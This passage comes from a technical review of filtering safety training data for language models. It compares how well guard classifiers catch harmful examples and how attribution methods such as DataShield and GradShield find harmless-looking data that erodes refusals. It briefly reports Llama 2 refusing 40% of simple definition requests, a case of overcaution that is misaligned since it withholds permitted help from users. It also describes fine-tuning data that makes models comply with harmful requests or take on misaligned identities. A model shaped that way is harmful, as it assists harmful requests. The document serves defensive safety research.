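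## How accurately classifiers find harmful examples

SafeDPO and the two selection rules assume the safety labels are correct. In a large dataset those labels usually come from a classifier, so its errors carry over to the filter. Researchers measure these errors by comparing the classifier's labels with human labels. The scores depend heavily on who wrote the human labels and on how much of the test set is harmful.

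### ToxicChat and the first Llama Guard

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on messages that people sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers did the labelling, and 7.1% of the 10,166 messages were toxic. The team ran existing classifiers at their recommended settings on half of the data, and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the other half.

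| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

On ToxicChat, Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 97% of the toxic ones. HateBERT did worse than picking messages at random. Training on similar data mattered most, since the same RoBERTa model found only 19% of toxic messages when it was trained on Jigsaw's comments. However, ToxicChat's labels cover users' messages, so these results are little help in predicting how well a classifier judges answers, which is what preference data requires.

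Llama Guard's original results are from the same year. Inan and colleagues reported these AUPRC figures:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's Moderation API | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own test, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| Meta's own test, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation test, prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

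Meta's and OpenAI's classifiers each scored highest on their own company's data, though OpenAI's led only narrowly. Llama Guard's 0.953 is mostly evidence that it had learned the rules of Meta's red team, because the same people labelled the training and test examples. About half of the answers in Meta's test data were unsafe, so guessing would score around 0.5, and Perspective's 0.699 is not much better. The ToxicChat scores are low but far above the roughly 0.07 that guessing would give.

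The first Llama Guard did much worse on answers that other groups had labelled. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that Llama Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 62.4% on four such test sets.

### Current guard models on answers

One of those four test sets is based on *XSTest*, whose prompts Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. The safe prompts include violence in video games, words with two senses ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), plain definitions, and absurd questions about real groups of people. The unsafe prompts are safe ones with a small change, such as replacing killing a Python process with killing a person.

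*WildGuard* describes a version of the test for guard models, in which language models answered the prompts and people labelled 446 of the answers. The paper reports 368 as harmful and 78 as benign, but these numbers are almost certainly swapped, since only 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe.

The table gives F1 on this set and four others. HarmBench and WildGuardTest pair harmful requests with labelled answers, and WildGuardTest also includes harmless requests. The first three rows come from *WildGuard* and the rest from *RealGuard* (2026), which tested existing guard models alongside a new one.

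| Guard model | HarmBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest answers | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API, 2024 | 20.6% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 46.6% | 16.9% |
| Llama Guard | 52.0% | 48.4% | 67.1% | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 64.2% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.8% | 44.9% | 67.7% | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 81.9% | 43.7% | 69.8% | 89.0% | 66.7% |
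| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.1% | 70.9% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 79.3% |

The OpenAI row is for a text-only model that the company has since retired. Llama Guard improved a great deal on HarmBench and WildGuardTest between versions 1 and 3, but it hardly changed on BeaverTails and got slightly worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. Version 4 is no better than version 3 overall.

F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether a model mostly misses harmful answers or wrongly flags harmless ones. Across the five sets, *RealGuard* reports an accuracy of 76% and a recall of 54% for Llama Guard 3, with nearly the same figures for Llama Guard 4. A developer who filtered similar data with either model at its default setting would leave almost half of the harmful answers in place.

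Some newer training data also contains a model's written reasoning, which tends to be long and untidy. Alibaba's Qwen Team tested guard models on human-labeled output from reasoning models (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 59%, and Qwen3Guard 8B had 84% in its strict mode.

### How often people agree with Llama Guard 3

The human labels in these tests are uncertain. Three people labelled every answer in WildGuardTest, and their agreement on harm had a kappa of only 0.50. A guard model's score is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which people agree.

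Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for Llama Guard 3 8B in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. Ten chat models each supplied 100 answers to requests from a collection of dangerous questions. Five team members labelled these 1,000 answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three of them judging each answer. The team released the labels as Egida-HSafe.

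Excluding uncertain labels, Llama Guard 3 agreed with a human rater 77.67% of the time on average. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that this is higher than the 75.48% agreement among the raters and conclude that the model is reliable.

The comparison flatters Llama Guard. The 75.48% appears to be the share of answers on which all three raters agreed, and three people agree less often than two. The appendix gives enough detail to work out the rate for two people. All three raters agreed on 726 answers, two of the three on 247, and none on 27. Each answer has three pairs of raters, so two raters agreed this often:

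(726 × 3 + 247 × 1) / (1,000 × 3) = 80.8%

Treating "uncertain" as a separate verdict lowered this figure. Llama Guard 3 therefore agreed with a person somewhat less often than two people agreed with each other.

The formula used earlier for BeaverTails gives a rough estimate of how much Llama Guard 3 could still improve. If two raters agree 80.8% of the time, each matches the majority's view about 89% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 would match it about 85% of the time. Its 77.67% agreement with the raters is a modest improvement over the 63% that a model would get by calling every answer safe.

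The raters also differed from one another. Agreement with Llama Guard 3 ranged from 74% for the oldest rater to 81% for one of the youngest. The two women marked 39% of answers unsafe and the three men 32%, although five people are too few to attribute the difference to gender. Agreement with the model was high on weapons, self-harm and cybercrime, and lower on misinformation.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

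A guard model with only two verdicts has to put borderline examples on one side or the other. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for examples whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Few examples in the Qwen Team's training data had such a label, so the team produced more in four steps:

1. They split the training data, about 1.19 million examples in all, into two halves.
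2. On the first half they trained models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. A model that sees more safe examples becomes more permissive, and one that sees more unsafe examples becomes stricter. (The report assigns the mixes the other way round when it describes this step, which contradicts its own finding.)
3. The strict and permissive models then labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the example became "controversial".
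4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to clean up the labels.

Developers can read the result in two ways. The strict reading counts controversial examples as unsafe, and the loose reading counts them as safe. These are the F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test set | Labels apply to | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Prompts | 91.4% | 76.0% |
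| OpenAI's moderation test | Prompts | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Answers | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| BeaverTails | Answers | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| XSTest answers | Answers | 92.1% | 93.7% |

Both columns use the same verdicts from the same model. Counting the borderline examples as safe instead of harmful lowers the score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by 14 on ToxicChat, because the people who labelled Aegis defined harm more strictly. A low score on one of these sets can therefore mean that the model follows a different policy from the labellers, in which case more training on the model's current policy would not raise the score.

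The Qwen Team's headline averages use whichever reading scores better on each test set, which a developer can't determine without labelled data. For prompts, this gives an average of 90.0%, while using either reading throughout gives about 86%. For answers, it makes almost no difference.

The label is an imperfect measure of policy. It marks examples on which two models disagreed, which can happen because an example is hard to understand or because reasonable people would judge it differently.

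Differing definitions also explain only part of Llama Guard's low scores on answers. Qwen3Guard's loose reading passes borderline answers too, yet it scores 85.5% on BeaverTails, compared with 70% for Llama Guard 4. Borderline cases can't account for that gap unless Qwen3Guard was trained on BeaverTails. Llama Guard 4 still misclassified more than a third of the sample after the *CourtGuard* audit changed BeaverTails labels to fit other policies.

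*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic test, comes closer to isolating classifier error because its labels and Llama Guard 4 use the same, or nearly the same, definition of harm. Two experts labeled 1,440 answers from Arabic chat models, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts followed the MLCommons categories, on which Meta based Llama Guard 4.

| Guard model | Accuracy | Recall | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
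|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of unsafe answers, 610. The answers were judged harmful by roughly Llama Guard 4's own standard, and it missed more than three quarters of them, so most of those misses are plain errors. The sample favours Qwen3Guard to some extent, because Abdelnasser and colleagues chose about half of the answers from those flagged by at least one of the three guard models. Harmful answers that all three missed are therefore rarer in the sample than in the full set.

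### What the base rate does to a good classifier

Even a classifier that does better than any in these tables can produce mostly false alarms. The table extends the earlier case of a filter that checks 100,000 examples, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. The middle row uses ToxicChat's rate of harmful examples, and the last row uses a rate close to that of BeaverTails.

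| Harmful share | Correct flags | False flags | Harmful examples missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 1,996 | 20 | 8% |
| 7.1% | 6,390 | 1,858 | 710 | 77% |
| 55% | 49,500 | 900 | 5,500 | 98% |

The classifier has the same recall (0.90) and false-alarm rate (0.02) in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds that an example is harmful by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. If the odds start at 1 to 499, a flag raises them to only about 1 to 11.

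The problem in ordinary chat data is false flags, because deleting everything the classifier flags would remove 11 harmless examples for each harmful one. The flagged examples are only 2% of the dataset, but they are not a random sample, so deleting them could matter more than deleting a random 2%, which would have little effect. Reviewing the 2,176 flagged examples by hand is a realistic alternative that would take about 36 hours at a minute each.

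A second classifier can do some of this work. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 162 of the correct flags and 40 of the false ones, for a precision of 80%. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same alarming words, so the gain would be smaller.

In safety data, the main problem is the harmful examples a classifier misses. At 98% precision, false flags are negligible, but the 5,500 missed examples would make up 11% of the data the developer kept. Reviewing 50,400 flagged examples would take 840 hours and find none of the missed ones. A developer would do better to spend that time on the examples that passed, starting with the chosen answers.

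The 2% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for safety data. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 18% of the safe Arabic answers, all of which responded to harmful requests. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary requests, such as those about recipes or homework.

### Who bears the false alarms

Early toxicity classifiers raised more false alarms on some kinds of text than on others. The best-known case is Perspective, which gave high scores to African-American English and to posts by and about LGBTQ people. Chat models had a similar weakness in 2023. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 40% of requests for simple definitions, such as "What is LSD?", and 16% of nonsensical questions about real groups. These prompts resemble much educational text, which has to name dangerous things to explain them.

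Current guard models seem to handle such text better when they read both the prompt and the answer. With the two counts corrected, Llama Guard 3's F1 of 90.4% on the XSTest answers means it raised at most 16 false alarms on the 368 benign ones, or about 4%.

False alarms are more common on answers to harmful requests, and they depend on the subject. Abdelnasser and colleagues published accuracy and recall for each harm category, with 120 answers in each. The false alarms of Qwen3Guard's strict reading can be worked out from these:

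| Subject of the request | Safe answers | Wrongly flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 87 | 31 | 36% |
| Sex-related crimes | 87 | 27 | 31% |
| Hate | 78 | 22 | 28% |
| Sexual content | 75 | 20 | 27% |
| Violent crimes | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Defamation | 77 | 1 | 1% |

The numbers are small, but the difference between the highest and lowest is too large to be chance. Safe answers to requests like these are mostly refusals, warnings and offers of other help, which are what a developer wants as the chosen answers in safety pairs. A filter that deleted every flagged answer would remove a third of the good examples on child abuse and almost none on defamation. The model would then have the fewest examples of refusals where a failure is most serious. On prompts about child sexual exploitation, Qwen3Guard caught 88% of the harmful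 answers, but its accuracy was slightly lower than that of a model that always answers "safe".

For languages other than English, missed harm is often the bigger problem. The Qwen Team ran several guard models on translated versions of the same answers:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| WildGuard | 74.5% | 70.8% | 68.0% | 44.4% |
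| PolyGuard | 77.7% | 70.4% | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.9% | 77.2% |

PolyGuard found only 6.7% of the harmful answers in *SalamahBench*, although these F1 scores suggest that it works as well in Arabic as in English. PolyGuard's developers built the translated test set and the model's training data from the same English source, which gave the model an advantage. A developer who filters data in another language needs labelled examples that speakers of the language wrote or at least checked.

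Guard models are even harder to assess on dialects. *SalamahBench* contains requests in five regional varieties of Arabic, but the chat models answered 98.5% of the labelled requests in formal standard Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore describe how guard models perform on dialect answers as unstudied.

Under the MLCommons rules, an answer that gives specialised medical, legal or financial advice can be safe if it tells the user to see a professional. Abdelnasser and colleagues left the specialised advice category out of their benchmark because they judged that current guard models can't assess such disclaimers reliably. A developer whose dataset includes health questions could switch the category off in Llama Guard 4, or have someone with medical training review the examples it flags.

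Even a small number of false alarms matters when they are concentrated on one group or subject. If a filter deletes most of the good answers that mention that group or subject, the remaining training data mentions it mainly in harmful requests. In Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment, this pattern was associated with over-refusal.

### Choosing a threshold

Many of the poor results above depend on the threshold as well as the classifier. Perspective's recall on ToxicChat was 2.7% at a threshold of 0.7, which Jigsaw recommended for online comments. Perspective seldom gave toxic messages a score that high, but its AUPRC of 0.532 on the same data shows that it still ranked them well above most other messages.

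Lin and colleagues used this ranking to reduce the number of messages they had to label. In a trial with 48 toxic messages, only one had a Perspective score below about 0.037. They therefore treated everything under that score as harmless and did not have to label 61% of the first 7,599 messages. At this threshold, Perspective has a recall of around 98% and a precision of around 18%, so it is too imprecise for deleting examples automatically but works quite well for selecting which ones a person should read.

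If a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold follows from the cost of each mistake. Let K be the cost of deleting a harmless example and M the cost of keeping a harmful one. Deleting an example with probability of harm p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × K, which gives

threshold = K / (K + M)

If keeping a harmful example is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, the right threshold is 0.1. The common threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses 0.5 for Google's guard model ShieldGemma, counting an answer as unsafe if its probability of violating any one of four policies exceeds 0.5. This threshold may be reasonable for comparing chat models, but a developer filtering chosen answers will usually care more about missing harmful ones, so a lower threshold would suit them better.

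To check calibration, the developer sorts the scores into bands, labels a sample from each, and compares each sample's share of harmful examples with its average score. The check has to use the data being filtered and should cover each language and major subject separately, because a score of 0.6 may correspond to a different probability of harm for an answer about sexual abuse than for one about theft.

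Combining guard models is another way to trade false positives against missed harmful examples. *RAG-Safety-Bench* labels an answer unsafe when at least two of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flag it. Abdelnasser and colleagues tried the same rule with their three guard models. Precision on their sample was about 86%, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard alone, but recall fell from 89% to 28.5% because the two weaker models often failed to flag harmful answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged. Flagging an answer when any of the models flags it would instead raise recall and lower precision.

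Recall is the hardest figure to estimate when harm is rare. In the example with 0.2% harmful data, 97,824 examples pass the filter and only 20 of them are harmful. A developer who checked 3,000 passed examples at random would most likely find one harmful example or none. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the passed examples, or 98, are harmful. Since the filter caught 180, that would mean a recall of at least 65%. Checking the highest-scoring passed examples first will find more of the missed ones for the same effort, provided the developer also samples some of the lowest-scoring ones, because a classifier gives low scores to kinds of harm it doesn't recognise.

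## Removing examples and retraining

To measure how much safer a filter makes a model, researchers remove the examples the classifier flags, retrain the model and test its answers. The classifier's accuracy isn't enough to show this, because the examples it misses could be the most damaging ones, and some examples make a model less safe without containing any harmful text.

Most of these experiments use SFT, which has no rejected answers, so their results apply most directly to the chosen answers in preference data. Most also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones fixed, so the same filter could have a different effect in full training.

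### DABUF and gradient similarity

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to something the model does. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a filter called DABUF, which looks for examples that would change the model in the same way as known harmful ones.

The gradient of an example's loss describes that change, with one number for each trainable parameter. In its basic form, the score compares the gradient of a training example z with the gradients of some known harmful examples, the seeds:

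score(z) = average over all seeds s of cos( ∇L(z), ∇L(s) ), where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

L is the SFT loss. The cosine is 1 when two examples push the parameters in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents an example from scoring high just because its gradient is large.

Harmful answers from the trained model work badly as seeds, though they would be convenient. In *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), using them with the small model Pythia 1B cut AUPRC on one test set from about 1.0 to below 0.01, no better than guessing. Pan and colleagues instead ran Llama Guard 3 on the training data, had people check what it flagged, and used the confirmed examples as seeds. A guard model that misses a lot can still supply a few good seeds, and the gradients can then help find similar examples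 that it missed. Kinds of harm that the guard model never flags will probably have no seeds.

Pan and colleagues hid 97 harmful examples among 41,573 benign ones in one test and 65 in another. They report a different ratio, but these counts give harmful shares of 0.23% and 0.16%, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.002. After filtering, they retrained the model with SFT and LoRA and tested it on only 30 prompts in one case and 20 in the other, so a single prompt changes the harmful-answer rate by 3.3 or 5 percentage points. If a model's true rate were 50%, a test with 20 prompts could easily give anything from 30% to 70%, so these tests can reliably detect only large effects.

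The 2026 version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, changes the method and renames it DRA. A harmful text contains many ordinary words and harmless facts, which make its gradient or activations resemble those of harmless texts. DRA reduces the noise from this harmless content in the seeds and the training examples before comparing them. The paper reports that DRA beats filters based mostly on guard models at finding examples that undermine a model's refusals and at detecting gender bias.

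### Guard models compared with attribution

*DATE-LM* compares more filters on a similar task. Pan and Jiaqi Ma worked on both it and DABUF, so it is not fully independent evidence. In it, Jiao and colleagues hid 66 to 97 harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary chat examples. In a harder version, they also added 66 to 121 examples in which a model safely refuses a harmful request, because real safety data would include such refusals.

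The table shows AUPRC averaged over three sources of harmful examples. Activation similarity compares the model's internal activations instead of its gradients. LESS is a gradient method that compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers before computing cosine similarity.

| Filter | Ordinary chat only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
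| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Activation similarity, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |

Activation similarity in the 8-billion-parameter model was almost perfect without the refusals, but fell well below both leading guard models when they were included. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to style, because refusals of harmful requests resemble harmful answers to them in many ways.

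A calculation supports this explanation. One of the sources, JailbreakBench, supplied 70 harmful answers and 100 refusals. A filter that recognised harmful requests but could not distinguish harmful answers from refusals would rank all 170 above the ordinary chat, in random order. Its AUPRC would be about 70/170, or 0.41. LESS with Pythia scored 1.00 on this source without the refusals and 0.48 with them, so its ranking apparently depended little on the answers themselves.

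The harder version is the relevant one for preference data, because a developer who filtered chosen answers by similarity to harmful seeds could delete many of the refusals that safety training depends on. The guard models read the answer in context, and their performance hardly changed. But they had other weaknesses. For example, Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.445 on harmful examples from ToxicChat.

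Jiao and colleagues also measured how much a perfect filter could achieve. They trained models with and without the hidden examples, and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4o gave it the worst of five grades.

| Test prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful-answer rate, trained on everything | Harmful-answer rate, trained on benign data only |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| XSTest | 86.0% | 62.0% |
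| JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 56.0% |

Even perfect filtering did not prevent most of the harmful answers. UltraChat, the ordinary chat data, evidently did not teach these models to refuse. The test sets also seem tiny, since all the percentages fit sets of 30, 10 and 30 prompts with five answers to each. The large gap on XSTest may therefore come from two or three prompts.

In another retraining experiment, the researchers removed the 30 highest-ranked examples. Filtering with LESS made models safer than the baseline filters did, although LESS had a lower AUPRC than the best guard models. A gradient method may find fewer harmful examples but pick the ones with the largest effect. This result applies to data without the added refusals, and even if all 30 removed examples were harmful, more than half of the harmful examples in each of the three sets would remain.

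### What the scoring costs

*DATE-LM* suggests that attribution takes a lot of computation. In a separate experiment on choosing useful training data, scoring 200,000 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one GPU using activation similarity and nine hours using gradient similarity, while training on the selected examples took an hour and a half. Jiao and colleagues put the total computation at 6 times that of training alone for activation similarity and 11 times for gradient similarity.

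These multiples are high because the developer scored 20 examples for every one used in training. A safety filter usually keeps most of the data, so scoring takes much less compute relative to training. Computing a gradient for every example takes about as much compute as one training pass through the data. If training makes four passes, scoring adds around 25% to the training compute. Computing activations requires only a forward pass, which takes about half as much compute as a gradient in LoRA training.

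### Toxicity probes

A toxicity probe uses the activations of a language model as the input to a very small classifier. A developer can build one in four steps:

1. Collect examples with labels, such as toxic and non-toxic answers.
2. Run each example through the language model and record the activations at one layer. Each token has its own list of numbers, and averaging the lists over the answer gives a single list, h.
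3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that σ( w · h + b ) is close to 1 for toxic examples and close to 0 for the others.
4. Run the training data through the same model and compute this score for every answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has only 4,097 adjustable parameters. The formula is almost the same as Perspective's last step, but h comes from the language model the developer wants to train, or from a related one.

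In an early study of DPO and toxicity, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used such a probe to explain the model rather than to filter its data. They trained it on GPT-2 medium's activations for Jigsaw's labelled comments, and it classified about 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then used its weights to find the parts of the network that promote toxic words. DPO left those parts almost unchanged but made the model's text less toxic by training it to avoid activating them.

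In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested probes as filters. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chat examples. Training on this mixture made a model give badly misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Each filter then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, and the researchers retrained the model.

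| Filter | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, a gradient method | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

A filter's recall doesn't fully predict how the retrained model will behave. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, yet the model retrained on its filtered data gave twice as many misaligned answers. This is another reason to retrain before choosing between filters with similar accuracy. The task was easier than most real filtering because half of the data was harmful and all of the harmful examples were about one subject.

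In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by ranking examples according to their effect on a direction inside the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that cause misalignment, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Their method outperformed the other attribution methods on all four. Approximations that needed less compute often matched standard gradient-based attribution.

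### Persona vectors and harmless-looking data

A developer can also get a direction without fitting a classifier. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for a trait such as sycophancy by taking the average activations of answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. To estimate how much training on an answer would strengthen the trait, a developer can project that answer onto the vector and compare the result with the projection of the answer the model would have given anyway.

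This comparison matters most for examples that contain nothing a guard model would flag. *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched ordinary training data for examples whose activations or gradients were close to those of harmful examples and far from those of safe ones. After fine-tuning on 100 of these harmless-looking examples, a model answered more than 70% of the harmful requests in the test. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) looks for such examples using the model's most safety-sensitive layers.

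Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, offer an explanation. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the activations of Llama 3 8B still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The tendency to comply had grown for both. To find the examples responsible, they took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and computed a compliance direction:

v = average activations of the harmful answers − average activations of the refusals

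Each training example then gets a score:

score = ( h(training answer) − h(model's own answer) ) · v / |v|

A high score means the training answer is more compliant than the one the model would have written. If the training answer projects to 3 and the model's own answer to 1, the score is 2. The method uses the layer that best separates compliance from refusal. To save time, it uses the activations at the end of the prompt in place of the model's own answer. The scores from this shortcut closely tracked GPT-4's ratings of compliance when the researchers averaged over whole datasets, but those averages are weaker evidence about individual examples.

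Guard models rank such data poorly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only the 1,000 highest-scoring or 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Here are the harmful-answer rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests:

| Examples used for training | Ranked by Llama Guard 3 | Ranked by DataShield |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest scores | 82.5% | 91.0% |
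| 1,000 lowest scores | 66.8% | 2.0% |

The rate was 12.8% before fine-tuning and 37% after training on 1,000 random examples. The examples that Llama Guard rated safest therefore did more damage than random ones. Almost nothing in Dolly is openly harmful, so Llama Guard probably ranked its examples by tiny differences in probability that have little to do with the effects of training on them. Llama Guard 3 also graded the answers, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

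A more realistic test removed the top-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. These are the rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model and data | Before tuning | All examples | 20% removed by DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
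| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

DataShield reduced the damage in every row, and by more than the four other filters in the comparison, but every model was still less safe than before tuning. The same was true on the other two benchmarks. Llama 3 tuned on Dolly still gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful requests. Either a fixed 20% cut is too small for some datasets, or the effect is spread over too many examples for any cut to remove it.

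The comparison lacks a version with a random 20% removed, which would show how much of the improvement comes from training on less data. The unfiltered results in the last row are identical on all three benchmarks to the results the paper gives for a different filter on Llama 3, so one of the two is presumably a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken safety. Deleting those from a preference dataset would also remove much of what teaches a chatbot to be useful. Adding safe refusals might work better when filtering alone leaves so much of the damage.

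### GradShield and a compromised reference model

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, measure safety directly instead of comparing examples with harmful seeds. They give the model a harmful prompt and compare the raw scores (z) of two possible first words. Refusals often start with "I", as in "I can't help", and harmful answers often start with "Sure". Their proxy for safety is

S = z( "I" ) − z( "Sure" )

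The harm score of a training example x is then

H(x) = g( ∇L(x) ) · ∇S

Here g is the adjustment the training algorithm makes to the gradient before using it. A training step on x changes the parameters by −η g( ∇L(x) ), where η is the step size, so it changes S by approximately −η H(x). If H(x) is positive, training on x therefore makes the model more likely to start a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues show that H approximates the effect of leaving out one example and retraining. They found that a single harmful prompt was enough to compute H.

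GradShield filters the data only if the model fails a safety test after fine-tuning on the full dataset. It fits one or two bell curves to the scores, depending on whether they form separate groups, and uses the fit to choose a threshold. If the retrained model is still unsafe, GradShield lowers the threshold and repeats the process, but it raises the threshold if the model has become too weak at its task.

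Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples of one of three kinds. The identity-shift examples contain little that is openly harmful but change how the assistant sees its role. The table gives harmful-answer rates:

| Filter | Explicitly harmful answers | Red-team conversations | Identity-shift examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
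| No filter | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Filtering with Llama Guard removed most of the damage from explicitly harmful examples, so it remains a sensible first filter. It did much worse on the identity-shift examples, where its result varied widely between five runs. OpenAI's service did better on those, but the spread between runs is too large to say which of the two works better. GradShield's result stayed near 1% in all five runs, and the model kept its ability to summarise.

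Filtering works less well when more of the data is harmful. When harmful examples made up half of the data, the harmful-answer rate was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When they made up 90% of the data, the rate was 95% after one round and 25% after two. The paper's claim that GradShield consistently keeps the rate below 6% therefore holds only with lighter contamination or enough rounds of filtering.

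GradShield also fails when the starting model has already learned from harmful data. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the loss −log p pushes the token's raw score (logit) up with a strength of 1 − p. This push is 0.95 if the model gives a harmful token a probability of 5%, but only 0.01 if earlier training has raised that probability to 99%. Another harmful example then changes the model very little and gets a low GradShield score, even though similar examples made the model unsafe.

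This condition matters for preference tuning, where the SFT model is the natural starting point. If a developer filtered the preference data but not the SFT data, the SFT model may already comply with harmful requests, and its gradients would be a poor guide to which pairs are harmful. The developer could reasonably compute the scores with an earlier, safer checkpoint instead. Hu and colleagues also assume that the safety test is reliable, so harmful behaviour that the test doesn't trigger would go unnoticed.

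### Filtering real preference pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies activation directions to a real DPO dataset. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, noticed that DPO had made the open model OLMo 2 7B comply with certain harmful requests that its SFT version refused. The data responsible was somewhere among 378,000 preference pairs, and nobody had planted it there.

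The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They ran both answers through the SFT model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted:

v = average over the prompts of [ h(DPO answer) − h(SFT answer) ]

score of a pair = cos( h(chosen) − h(rejected), v )

Unlike the SFT filters' scores, this score reverses sign when the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. A pair that teaches compliance scores high, and swapping its labels gives a negative score of the same size. As a result, a chosen refusal is no longer mistaken for a harmful answer just because both respond to the same prompt.

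Goodfire then changed the data in several ways, repeated DPO from the SFT model each time, and tested the results on 120 other prompts.

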